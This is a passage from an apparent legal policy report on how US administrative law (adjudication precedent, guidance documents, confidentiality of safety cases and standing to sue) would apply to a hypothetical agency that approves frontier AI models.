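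Congress can also require an agency to set standards by rule instead of case by case. If the example statute required the agency to judge safety cases "under criteria that the agency has set by rule", the agency could not develop those criteria through individual approvals. A deadline for writing rules, like those in the FRONTIER Act, constrains the agency less, because an agency that misses a deadline does not necessarily lose its power to decide cases in the meantime.

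### Three approvals in one year

Suppose that in January the agency approves the general-purpose assistant from the earlier example. The agency explains that the model solved three of 100 tasks that biosecurity experts wrote to test whether it could help someone make a weapon. The agency adds that it considers a model safe enough to release to everyone if the model solves no more than five. In June a second developer's model solves two, and the agency approves it. In November a third developer's model solves eight. The agency cites its January decision and approves the model only for use by vetted laboratories. The third developer complains that it never had a chance to comment on the limit of five.

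The limit is probably ordinary precedent. The agency used it to decide the January application and then applied it directly to the third developer. Under the lead opinion in *Wyman-Gordon*, past decisions can guide an agency's later ones, as long as they don't automatically bind anyone outside the case. The agency should therefore be willing to reconsider the limit. If the developer argues that six of the eight tasks are in any school textbook, the agency can reject the argument, but it should explain why.

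Under section 552(a)(2) of title 5, the agency also generally can't cite the January decision as precedent against a later applicant unless it has published or indexed the decision and made it available, or the applicant actually knew about it in time. But this doesn't require the agency to explain its approvals. It could approve the first model without mentioning a limit, which would leave later applicants and the public with little guidance.

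A few changes to the facts would make the limit look like an unpublished rule. The agency might have approved the January model even though it solved seven tasks, while announcing a limit of five for applications filed after March 1, which is very close to what the NLRB did in *Excelsior*. Or the agency's staff might refuse to consider the textbook argument in November, saying that the January decision binds them. An NLRB official gave Wyman-Gordon much the same answer. If the agency returned unread every application with a score above five, its practice would resemble the elephant-trophy findings in *Safari Club*, which ruled out a whole category of applications in advance.

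Even then, the third developer might not gain much. Wyman-Gordon had to produce its list because nobody doubted that the NLRB would order it to do so again. A court would be more likely to send the AI developer's case back to the agency, because the textbook argument might change the outcome. But the agency could then consider the argument and impose the same condition without inviting public comment.

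Outsiders who think five is too many have fewer options. They may learn about the limit only when the agency publishes its January decision. The APA lets them petition for a rule, but the agency can refuse if it gives a reasonable explanation.

### Is this a good way to regulate frontier AI?

The reasons the Court gave in *Chenery* fit frontier AI well. Experts don't yet agree on which tests show that a model is safe. By deciding individual applications, the agency can learn from each model and correct its mistakes without writing a new rule each time. It also doesn't have to answer questions about models that nobody has built.

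These reasons support case-by-case decisions much better for test methods than for how much risk the public should bear. In *Bell Aerospace*, buyers' jobs varied from company to company, but an acceptable chance of catastrophe shouldn't depend on which developer is applying. Individual decisions also aren't always quicker in the long run. ACUS's *Facilitating the Use of Rulemaking by the NLRB* (1991) recounts that the NLRB, after decades of criticism for avoiding rules, turned to notice and comment in 1987 to escape costly case-by-case litigation.

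Standards that emerge from cases are also harder to notice. Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Wyman-Gordon*, quoted a scholar's warning that a questionable rule is more likely to survive when it is "submerged in the facts of a given case". He thought agencies learn from outsiders, and gave the example of a proposed federal rule on where to build freeways. Every state's governor attended the hearing or sent someone, and the government revised the rule.

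The first applicant would have unusual influence. In the example, the first developer could propose the biosecurity tasks and argue for a limit that its own model met comfortably. Later developers would have to meet that limit or persuade the agency to change it, and they might not be able to read the safety case behind it. Going first is also risky, because the first developer has to apply without knowing what the agency will accept. But a large company can bear that risk more easily than a small one, and it would often be the first to have a model ready.

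An agency could reduce these problems by inviting public comment, as *Neustar* allows, before it decides a case that is likely to set a precedent. The NLRB did something similar in *Excelsior*, but invited only groups it selected. An AI agency could invite public comment on its first few approvals and propose a rule once it knew which questions kept coming up.

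## Can an agency set the approval criteria in guidance without comment?

An agency can publish its approval criteria as guidance without taking public comment, as long as it remains willing to approve a safety case that doesn't meet them. If applicants must meet the criteria, the criteria are a binding rule, and the agency has to take comment before issuing them. To decide whether the criteria are binding, a court would look mainly at the wording when the guidance is new, and after a few years also at how the agency had treated applicants.

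Developers may well prefer guidance to nothing. In mid-2026 Dean Ball, a former White House staffer about to join OpenAI, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody knew what a model had to do to pass the government's nominally voluntary testing.

### The three exceptions

Section 553(b)(A) of the APA exempts interpretive rules, general statements of policy, and rules of agency organization, procedure or practice from notice and comment.

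An interpretive rule explains what the agency thinks an existing law means. The example statute forbids the "release" of an unapproved model, so the agency might announce that giving 500 outside testers access counts as a release. The D.C. Circuit accepted something similar in *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration* (1993). Mine operators had to report certain lung diseases within ten days of a diagnosis. In policy letters issued without comment, the agency said that an x-ray counted as a diagnosis if it reached a certain rating on an international scale. The court held that these letters were interpretive rules.

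In a general statement of policy, an agency tells the public how it plans to use discretion it already has. For example, the agency could announce that it expects to limit most first approvals to one year but will consider a longer period if a developer gives a good reason.

A procedural rule might require developers to file safety cases in a standard format with a ten-page summary. The D.C. Circuit applied the exception for procedural rules in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), in an opinion by Judge Kavanaugh. The EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers had agreed to review 108 stalled applications for mining permits together. The court held that this arrangement was procedural because it did not alter anyone's rights, and the Corps still decided each permit under the same criteria. An AI agency would have more trouble defending a filing instruction as procedural if it required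 tests by an outside laboratory, because that would change what a developer had to prove.

These exceptions excuse an agency from taking comment, but they don't give its documents legal force. As ACUS (1992) explains, an agency can't use such a document to bind the public unless the document is an interpretive rule. Even then, the obligation comes from the law the agency is interpreting.

### Does the document have legal effect?

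LexPlug's *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Administration* summarizes the court's test for telling binding rules from interpretive ones. A rule is binding if the agency needs it before it can enforce anything, published it in the Code of Federal Regulations, explicitly invoked its power to make law, or used it to amend an earlier binding rule. The court has since given little weight to publication in the Code.

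The answer to the first question would favor an AI agency, because under the example statute it could refuse a dangerous model even if it had never published any criteria. The fourth question would matter if the agency had already made a rule. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, a Congressional Research Service paper, explains that agencies generally have to follow the same procedure to change a binding rule as to issue one. If a rule allowed models to solve up to five of 100 biosecurity tasks, the agency could not use guidance to lower the limit to three.

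Numerical criteria are harder to defend as interpretations. The D.C. Circuit said in *American Mining Congress* that a rule can be interpretive even if it draws "crisper and more detailed lines" than the law it interprets. But in *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, refused to treat a required fence height as an interpretation. A regulation required animal enclosures to be suitably strong, and an internal memo required an eight-foot fence around lions and tigers. The court ruled for a dealer with a six-foot fence because no one could derive exactly eight feet by interpreting the regulation.

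The one-in-ten-million risk threshold has the same weakness, because an agency cannot derive that number by interpreting the word "adequate." To put the threshold in guidance, the agency would have to call it a statement of policy and leave itself room to depart from it.

### Does the agency treat it as binding?

The leading case on policy statements, *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), also concerned a number, the FDA's "action level" for aflatoxin, a poison that mold produces in corn. According to an earlier opinion by Judge Starr in the same litigation, the FDA had adopted the level informally and sometimes granted exemptions. The FDA argued that the level merely guided its enforcement. The D.C. Circuit held that it was a binding rule, partly because the FDA had written as if any food above the level was illegal. The exemptions also counted against the FDA, because they would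 have been unnecessary if the level weren't binding.

In 1990, the FDA responded by making its action levels non-binding. Under its compliance guide for aflatoxins in animal feed, the agency may act below the level or decline to act above it. Yet the levels remain influential, according to Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*. The consumer groups had won their lawsuit, but the FDA could keep using the levels without taking comment.

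The EPA lost a similar case, *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), over 19 pages of guidance on air pollution permits. An earlier rule required states to add regular monitoring to a permit if the underlying pollution standard had none. Under the guidance, states also had to check whether existing monitoring was good enough and, if not, require more. The guidance ended with a disclaimer that it was "intended solely as guidance", which Judge Randolph called boilerplate. He wrote that the rest "reads like a ukase", a decree of the Russian tsars. The court held that the EPA had in effect amended its rule and could not do so without notice and comment.

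Randolph also listed signs that an agency's guidance is binding in practice. For example, the agency may treat it like a binding rule, base enforcement on it, or lead people to believe that a permit will be invalid unless it complies with the guidance. The document's label makes little difference. In a 1997 opinion by Judge Silberman, the D.C. Circuit rejected the FDA's claim that it could use a notice titled "Guidance" to regulate drugs for a type of medical scan without public comment.

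The EPA won on its guidance in *National Mining*. The guidance recommended a limit on salt levels in streams near Appalachian coal mines. It contained disclaimers throughout and no relevant commands, and the EPA conceded that states were "free to ignore it". Mining companies complained that they had no real choice, because the EPA would block permits that exceeded the limit. The court replied that companies may feel pressure when "the writing is on the wall", but that this doesn't make guidance binding.

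These decisions are hard to reconcile fully. The Congressional Research Service reports that some courts focus on a document's legal consequences and others on its practical effects. In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2019), the D.C. Circuit gave up on a universal test and told judges to start with the statutes and regulations that govern the particular action. The details of an AI statute could therefore decide whether the criteria need public comment. If the statute let the agency reject any application that missed its published criteria, even mildly worded guidance would have legal consequences.

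### "Will ordinarily accept" and "must"

Suppose the agency wants to put its limit of five biosecurity tasks into guidance, and its lawyers draft two versions:

- "The agency will ordinarily accept a safety case if the model solves no more than five of the 100 tasks."
- "A safety case must show that the model solves no more than five of the 100 tasks."

A court would probably treat "will ordinarily accept" as a statement of policy. The agency could still refuse a model that solved four tasks if the developer had run the tests badly, and could still approve one that solved eight. The D.C. Circuit repeated in *National Mining* that an agency applying a policy must be ready to defend it "just as if the policy statement had never been issued", so the agency would have to explain why eight tasks is too many if it refused the second model.

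A court would almost certainly strike down the "must" version if the agency issued it without comment. Kavanaugh wrote that binding requirements for getting a permit or license are legislative rules, which generally need comment. Under *Appalachian Power*, a disclaimer at the end wouldn't change that. The agency could safely use "must" only to repeat a duty that the statute or a valid rule already imposed. As with a limit announced in an earlier decision, having the sentence struck down would not by itself get a model approved.

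Suppose the agency publishes the "ordinarily" version and decides 20 applications over several years. It approves all 12 models that solved five tasks or fewer and refuses all eight that solved more. The rejected developers argue that "ordinarily" has meant "always" in practice.

The pattern would help them, but it wouldn't prove their case, since perhaps none of the eight had a good argument for an exception. The agency's explanations would matter more. The agency would probably win if it had examined each model and explained why the extra tasks made that model dangerous, but it could well lose if its letters cited only the guidance.

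Courts sometimes consider how often an agency refuses applications when judging whether its discretion is real. In *Texas v. United States* (2015), the Fifth Circuit blocked an immigration program that officials said involved case-by-case discretion. The court doubted that the discretion was real, partly because officials had refused only about 5 percent of applications under a similar program. The Supreme Court split evenly, which left the decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

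A court might have no pattern of agency decisions on frontier AI to examine, because developers would read the guidance before training a model and try to stay under the limit. If nobody applied with a score above five, the agency would never have to decide whether to make an exception, and a court could not tell whether it would have made one.

The "ordinarily" version poses a risk to outsiders because it would make approval fairly easy for any model that passes. A biosecurity group that thinks the tasks are too easy would want to object before the agency published the guidance. The group could argue that the agency had bound itself, though the word "ordinarily" would make that argument harder to win. The FDA's opponents in *Young* were also outsiders who thought the agency was too lenient, and the D.C. Circuit treated the action levels as a rule partly because they limited the FDA's own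 discretion.

### Changing an interpretation

An agency can also reverse an interpretive rule without comment. In 2006 the Department of Labor advised that mortgage-loan officers were generally not entitled to overtime pay, and in 2010 it reversed that position. The D.C. Circuit had held for years that an agency needed comment to change a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that doctrine in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), because the APA applies the same procedure to changing a rule as to making it. So if the AI agency didn't need comment to decide that access for 500 testers was a release, it wouldn't need comment to reverse that decision.

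The agency would still have to justify the change, as in the e-cigarette case. In a brief in *Perez*, the National Mining Association argued that if an agency reverses itself without comment, it should also lose judicial deference to its interpretations. The Supreme Court has since moved some way in that direction. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges may still defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation, but they will rarely do so if the reading surprises people.

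*Loper Bright* ended courts' duty to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A judge may still find the agency's reading persuasive, especially if it is careful and consistent, but could also disagree with the agency about whether giving testers access counts as a release.

*Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, which affects guidance less than binding rules. As Kavanaugh noted in 2014, courts generally deferred to binding rules under *Chevron* but often didn't defer to interpretive rules or policy statements. An agency that took comment was therefore more likely to have its reading of the statute upheld. *Loper Bright* removed most of that advantage, so agencies have one less reason to make a binding rule instead of issuing guidance.

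The agency would have more freedom with the word "adequate". The Court said in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion through terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", and "adequate" seems similar. A judge would probably ask whether a limit of five tasks was reasonable and well explained, rather than choose a different limit.

### How to add comment to guidance

Congress has required public participation in FDA guidance since 1997, under section 371(h) of title 21 of the U.S. Code. The public must be able to participate before the FDA puts important guidance into effect, including guidance on complex scientific issues, unless prior participation is not feasible or appropriate. Almost any criteria for AI safety cases would raise complex scientific issues.

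Under section 10.115 of its regulations, the FDA announces draft guidance in the Federal Register, takes comments and then prepares a final version. It must review the comments, but the regulation doesn't require it to answer them. It can issue minor guidance first and take comments later. Guidance can't use words like "must" unless the FDA is describing an existing legal requirement, and companies can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

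FDA staff may depart from guidance only if they have a good reason and a supervisor agrees. This protects companies from arbitrary treatment, but it could also make staff too rigid, because a reviewer who needs permission to make an exception may find it easier to refuse. That kind of rigidity can lead courts to rule against an agency.

Congress could go further, as it has for Medicare. The Medicare statute requires at least 60 days of comment on certain policies that change a "substantive legal standard". The Supreme Court held in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019) that the APA's exception for interpretive rules doesn't apply to that requirement. Similar wording in an AI statute might require comment even on criteria worded with "ordinarily".

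The White House has its own requirements for guidance. A 2007 bulletin from the White House budget office tells agencies to take and answer comments on guidance likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. A limit on which frontier models can go on sale would easily qualify, but the bulletin gives nobody a right to sue. President Trump extended the comment requirement to more guidance in 2019, and President Biden revoked that order in 2021. In January 2025, Trump canceled Biden's revocation without expressly restoring his own order. He also ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and that order treats guidance documents as regulations. An AI agency therefore could not rely on avoiding White House control by issuing guidance instead of a regulation.

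Agencies can also take comment voluntarily, which ACUS has long encouraged. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has done this for its AI guidelines. In July 2024 it published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. It took comments, published a revised draft in January 2025 and took comments on that draft until March. In January 2026, the Center asked for comments on the security of AI agents and on draft practices for benchmark tests of language models.

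An approval agency could learn a lot from the comments on NIST's guidelines, but it could not make the guidelines binding criteria just by citing them. NIST had asked for comments on voluntary advice, and a developer that saw no need to object to a suggestion might have objected strongly to a condition for releasing its model. Section 553 would entitle that developer to a new chance to comment.

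## How can a public proceeding protect dangerous or secret information?

An agency can let the public take part in a decision without publishing everything behind it. It can publish some of a safety case, show other parts to named outsiders who promise to keep them secret, and restrict the most dangerous details to officials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already works roughly this way. An AI agency would need its own rules from Congress, because ordinary government secrecy law would let a developer keep most of a safety case private and does not consistently protect information whose only reason for secrecy is that it is dangerous.

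### What the law keeps secret by default

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Three matter most for a safety case.

Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. It could classify its own tests of a model, but often couldn't classify a developer's private report on the same dangers. The Atomic Energy Act goes further, making certain weapons and reactor data secret no matter who creates it.

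Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must either leave the agency no discretion over whether to withhold the information or set particular criteria for withholding it. If Congress passed the statute after 2009, it must also cite the exemption.

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether publishing what a company had to submit would cause it substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer could claim that nearly every page of a safety case meets this standard.

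The sentence suggested earlier for the example statute would make the agency publish the safety case "except for legally protected information". After *Argus Leader*, that exception could cover most of the document, and the agency couldn't choose to publish the protected parts anyway. FOIA's exemptions permit secrecy without requiring it, but the Trade Secrets Act makes unauthorized disclosure a crime, and the D.C. Circuit has read that ban to cover at least as much as Exemption 4. Under *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a regulation can authorize disclosure only if it is a binding rule, based on power granted by Congress and adopted through the required procedure, normally notice and comment.

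It would be simpler for Congress to list the parts of a safety case that the agency must publish. A list would also reduce the risk that developers could claim compensation for disclosed trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that disclosing a trade secret can be a taking of property if the government had promised to keep it confidential. The Court found no taking where the company knew the disclosure rules when it submitted the data.

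An agency also needs a specific legal provision to withhold dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a man living near Puget Sound asked for maps showing how far damage from an explosion at a naval weapons depot could reach. The Navy withheld them under an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court accepted that the security concern was serious but held that the exemption didn't cover the maps, and suggested that the Navy could turn to Congress if no other exemption applied.

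### How the NRC shares secrets with critics

NRC licensing documents are public unless an exemption applies. eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* (10 CFR 2.390) requires a company that wants to keep commercial information secret to mark the pages and have one of its senior officials swear an affidavit specifying the harm from disclosure. If the NRC agrees that the information is confidential, it must still weigh the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for the decision, so it can publish even a genuine trade secret. The company can't withdraw a document that forms part of the basis for an official decision.

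The NRC used to consider competitive harm when deciding whether information was confidential at all. Section 2.390 no longer includes that factor, which was similar to the test rejected in *Argus Leader*. The NRC last amended the section in November 2025 as part of a package of rule changes. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), the package removed provisions the agency considered redundant or inconsistent with statutes.

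The NRC can withhold a document from the public but still let the parties to a case read it under a protective order, and it can close the hearing while they discuss it. It treats two kinds of unclassified material differently. "Safeguards information" covers detailed security measures at nuclear sites, and "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information" includes trade secrets and less sensitive security material.

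NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) sets out the steps for a uranium enrichment plant that the company Orano wants to build in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The clock starts when the notice appears in the Federal Register:

1. By day 10, an outsider must request access. The request has to describe a particular interest that the plant could harm and explain why the public version of a document isn't enough. For safeguards information, the outsider must also name every proposed reader, explain which specific objection requires the information, and show that someone on the team has the technical skill to use it. Each reader generally submits to a background check, including fingerprints, and pays $403.
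2. By day 20, NRC staff decide whether the outsider is likely to qualify as a party and needs the information. The outsider then has five days to challenge a refusal. A party whose interests would suffer from the release, such as Orano, has five days to challenge a grant of access to the less sensitive material.
3. By day 40, the staff finish any redactions to the less sensitive documents and request a protective order. For safeguards information the deadline is day 190, to allow for the background check.
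4. By day 60, the outsider must petition to join the case and file every objection that doesn't depend on protected information.
5. Once the presiding officer approves the protective order, the readers have three days to file signed nondisclosure agreements and then get access.
6. They have 25 more days to file objections based on what they read, or until the ordinary deadline if that is later.

The NRC attached a similar access order to a February 2026 notice about two small reactors. Some of Orano's application is classified, and anyone who wants to read those parts, including Orano's own lawyers and the NRC's staff, needs a security clearance.

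The deadlines for safeguards information leave little time for a hearing. If the staff took until day 190 and the presiding officer approved the order that day, the new objections would be due on day 218 and the last replies on day 250. The licensing board is supposed to decide the whole case by day 315.

Future cases could leave even less time for background checks. The NRC finished its overhaul of contested hearings in November 2026, and National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency expects to complete the simplest cases in under six months. A background check that took the full 180 days would outlast such a case. The problem may be rare, because simple cases seldom depend on security secrets, but it isn't limited to new plants. In *Vistra Operations Company LLC, and Energy Harbor Nuclear Generation, LLC* (2026), the NRC offered access to safeguards information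 in a case about amending one existing reactor's license.

An AI agency should probably copy the steps but do the background checks in advance. It could keep a list of cleared biologists and security researchers who could start reading the day a developer applied.

### Who may look in other agencies' cases

In trade-remedy cases, the Commerce Department and the International Trade Commission (ITC) decide whether unfairly priced or subsidized imports are hurting US producers. Each side needs the other's prices and costs to argue its case, so Congress requires the agencies to share most of this information under a protective order. Mainly lawyers see it, but the ITC also gives access to economists and other experts, usually under a lawyer's direction. People with access may not take part in a company's competitive decisions, such as what to charge. The agency can bar anyone who breaks the order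 from practicing before it for up to seven years.

The FCC issues similar orders when it reviews large mergers. These typically let outside lawyers and consultants read the most sensitive material, and they count a nonprofit's own lawyers and experts as outside ones, so a consumer group doesn't have to hire a law firm to see it. The FCC can fine violators, bar them from practicing before it, or refuse them access in later cases.

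An agency must justify even this limited disclosure. While reviewing a proposed merger between Comcast and Time Warner Cable, the FCC planned to show television networks' contracts to other participants under a protective order. The D.C. Circuit blocked the plan in *CBS Corp. v. FCC* (2015) because the FCC hadn't adequately explained why the other participants needed to see the contracts. An AI agency that gave outside experts access to a developer's test scripts should expect the same challenge, unless its statute expressly required that access.

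The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) lets a wider range of people request protected information. It restricts engineering details of power grids, dams and pipelines that could help someone plan an attack, but requesters don't have to be lawyers, experts or parties to a case. They must explain why they need the information and sign a nondisclosure agreement. FERC can audit how they handle it, and a violation can lead to loss of access and legal action. In 2015 Congress passed a statute exempting this information from FOIA, and AI safety information would need a similar statute to be withheld under Exemption 3.

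For a safety case, access for experts matters more than access for lawyers, because the hardest disputes would be about whether the tests were good enough. The usual ban on access by competitive decision-makers would cause more trouble than in trade cases, because many of the people best able to judge a dangerous-capability test work for rival developers, and some of them help decide what those companies build. The agency would have to rely more on experts from universities, nonprofits and independent testing firms.

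### When nobody outside may look

The Supreme Court has accepted that an agency may have a legal duty without having to prove publicly that it has complied. In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the Navy had built bunkers in Hawaii that could hold nuclear weapons. Local groups argued that it had to publish an environmental impact statement about storing the weapons there, but for security reasons the Navy couldn't confirm or deny that it planned to store them. The Court held that the Navy didn't have to publish a statement. If it did plan to store the weapons, it had to prepare one for its own use, but no court could check whether it had.

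The NRC relied on *Weinberger* when San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California citizens' group, opposed a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The group wanted the environmental review to cover terrorist attacks. The NRC refused, partly because it said it couldn't discuss the subject in public. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument. It read *Weinberger* as allowing an agency to change its procedure while still requiring it to consider the issue. The court added that even if the NRC had to keep its analysis secret, it hadn't explained why the public couldn't submit information. The Third Circuit later disagreed that environmental law required the NRC to consider terrorism, but on grounds of causation, not secrecy.

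The NRC then studied the risk of an attack, found it insignificant and withheld much of its reasoning. The group asked for a closed hearing where its representatives could examine the secret material. The NRC refused, and in 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal. The NRC's rules allow closed sessions, but the court found that no statute required one here.

For AI, the first ruling is a good argument that secrecy alone doesn't justify refusing public comment, since a biologist can warn the agency without reading the safety case. The second, however, suggests that if Congress wants outsiders to see protected information, it should say so expressly.

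### Sorting a safety case

The table applies this to the general-purpose assistant in the example, which solved three of 100 biosecurity tasks. Some parts of the safety case have to be split because a summary can be safe to publish even when the details aren't.

| Part of the safety case | Who could read it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk claims, including the one-in-ten-million objective, the main argument and its assumptions | Public | People can judge how much risk to accept, and the claims give an attacker little help |
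| Test scores, who ran the tests and how long they tried | Public | Outsiders can question the effort and compare models |
| Test questions and scripts | Protected access | Experts need them to judge difficulty, but publication could let developers train models on the answers |
| Safeguard weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed | Protected access, with a public summary after a fix | Attackers could use them at once, but outside researchers may know whether a fix will work |
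| Weight security: the standard met and the result of any audit | Public | People can tell whether the developer claims protection against criminals or foreign governments |
| Weight security: network plans and known gaps | Government only | A thief would gain a lot, and few commenters need them |
| Dangerous-capability details, such as answers that would help someone make a weapon | Government only | Nobody can undo a leak |

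The withholding in the last row is the hardest to accept, because it hides the evidence for the most important claim. The scores show that the model solved three tasks, but one of its wrong answers might still have contained most of what someone needs to make a weapon. The agency could have a few cleared experts from outside the government read the answers and publish their conclusion. The NRC's treatment of classified documents shows that outsiders with a clearance and a need to know can see even the most secret category.

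Congress could replace the exception in the earlier sentence with something more specific:

> The agency shall publish the parts of the safety case listed in this section, even if they are commercially confidential. It shall let qualified persons read the protected parts under a protective order and comment on them before it decides.

The agency could define "qualified persons" by rule, after public comment, and would have to exclude people who make competitive decisions for rival developers.

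### The price of protected access

Protected access takes longer than ordinary comment. In the Orano case, staff have until day 40 to finish redacting the less sensitive documents. A 30-day comment period for an AI model would end before the experts had read anything, so they would need a separate period that started when they got access. That might add a few weeks to the decision if the experts were cleared in advance, but it could add six months if background checks followed the NRC's schedule.

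Small groups would struggle to use the system. Under the Orano order, a group has ten days to notice the application, find an expert and explain what it needs from a document it hasn't read. The fee of $403 per person is small compared with paying an expert or setting up storage that meets the NRC's security rules. The NRC lets people read safeguards information at an approved location instead of storing it themselves, and it dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers. An AI agency could also pay independent reviewers, since relying on volunteers would favor well-funded groups.

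Experts who accept access give up some of their freedom to speak. A biologist who concludes that the 100 tasks were too easy could tell the agency why, but she couldn't show the tasks to colleagues or explain the flaw to a journalist. If the agency approved the model anyway, the public might see only redacted versions of her objection and the agency's reply. She could generally still publish what she had learned independently. In *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a court order against publishing information obtained through a lawsuit, partly because the newspaper could still publish the same facts if it got them from other sources. But it is difficult to prove where an idea came from, so a researcher who studies similar weaknesses for a living might sensibly decline access.

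## Who could challenge an approval in court?

Most people who object to an approval can't challenge it in court, though a developer can nearly always sue if the agency refuses its application. Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the decision caused and that the court could remedy. A reasonable fear that a model is dangerous usually isn't enough. A right to comment would not by itself give outsiders standing, though it would improve their chances of winning if they had it.

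### What a court can review

Sections 701 to 706 of the APA govern court review when the agency's own statute doesn't. Section 704 covers "final agency action", and under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. An approval under the example statute meets both conditions, since it makes the release lawful, but a letter in which the agency asks the developer to repeat a test meets neither.

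Congress can rule out review, as it largely has for export controls. Section 701 also bars review of decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the FDA to act against the drugs states used for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that courts presumptively can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. So if an approved model turned out to be dangerous and the agency left it on the market, outsiders probably couldn't challenge that inaction unless the statute specified when the agency had to act.

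When a court does review an approval, it asks whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious, or broke some other law, rather than deciding for itself whether the model is safe. An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence. An approval might fail if the agency overlooked that testers had spent only two days on the biosecurity tasks. But in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be most deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise, and a safety case consists largely of such predictions.

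The court normally reviews only the record the agency had when it decided. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal official had refused to charter a new bank and explained why in a short letter. The Supreme Court held that judges should work from the existing record. If the record doesn't explain the decision well enough, they should get a fuller explanation from the agency instead of holding a trial. If an AI agency approved a model without public comment, its record might contain little besides the safety case and the staff's own analysis. A biologist who found a flaw in the tests a month after the approval generally couldn't use it to challenge the decision in court.

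### The doctors who opposed a drug

The Supreme Court's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) is the closest precedent for a challenge by a model's opponents. In 2016 and 2021, the FDA made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get, for instance by allowing its use up to ten weeks into a pregnancy instead of seven. Several doctors and four medical associations sued. None of them prescribed or used the drug.

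The Court unanimously held that the doctors lacked standing. According to the opinion, reprinted by FindLaw (2024), a person whom a regulation directly restricts can almost always sue, but someone who objects to the government's treatment of others must show a predictable chain of events leading to their own injury. The doctors argued that they might have to act against their consciences by treating patients with complications, but the Court replied that federal law let them refuse. They also argued that extra emergency patients would take up their time and money, which the Court found too speculative. It added that a doctor can't challenge a higher speed limit on the grounds that more crash victims might arrive at the hospital.

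The associations had spent money on studies and petitions against the FDA's decisions, but the Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". It also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue. If nobody has standing, opponents have to take their complaint to the agency, the President or Congress.

Some outsiders can still challenge a product approval. The Court listed competitors, suppliers, retailers and customers among those who may suffer economic injury when the government regulates another business too little or too much. At the oral argument, transcribed by Rev (2024), the government's lawyer said competing manufacturers had sometimes sued over drug approvals.

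### Is a small risk an injury?

Opponents of an AI model would mostly be complaining about harm that hasn't happened. The D.C. Circuit has sometimes accepted an increased risk of harm as an injury. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged a rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The court first held that the group lacked standing, then withdrew that opinion. By one estimate, the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of getting nonfatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get it. The court found this enough for standing, although the group lost on the merits.

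The same court was stricter a year later in *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a challenge to a standard for tire-pressure warning systems. Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, wrote that challengers must show both a substantial increase in the risk of harm and a substantial probability of harm after that increase. He worried that otherwise nearly anyone could sue over nearly any safety rule. The court asked Public Citizen for more evidence, then dismissed its challenge in 2008 for lack of standing.

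The one-in-ten-million objective from the example would make this test very hard to meet. Even if a catastrophe killed everyone on Earth, each person's chance of dying in it would be 1 in 10 million per year, and the model would have to stay in use for 50 years for that risk to add up to the 1 in 200,000 that sufficed in *NRDC*. If the catastrophe killed 1,000 people at random in a country of 340 million, each person's chance would be about 1 in 3.4 trillion per year.

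Challengers would have two replies. They could argue that the tests were poor and the true risk is much higher, but they would need expert evidence for their own figure, and the details might be in a part of the safety case they can't read. They could also cite *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a D.C. Circuit case about forest fires in which the court said that the more drastic the injury, the smaller the increase in probability needed for standing. That principle suits AI catastrophes well but is harder to reconcile with *Public Citizen*, where the feared injuries included deaths in car crashes.

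In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups sued after the Forest Service stopped taking public comments on small timber sales and fire-recovery projects. They settled their dispute over the only project that a member had shown would harm him. The Supreme Court then held 5–4 that the groups could not challenge the policy in the abstract. Losing a procedural right is not an injury unless it affects some concrete interest, such as a member's plan to hike in a particular forest.

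The Court in *Summers* also refused to assume from statistics that some member of a large group would be harmed. A group normally has to identify an injured member, unless the challenged action affects all its members. A risk to everyone might fit that exception, but the group would still have to show that the risk was large enough to count as an injury.

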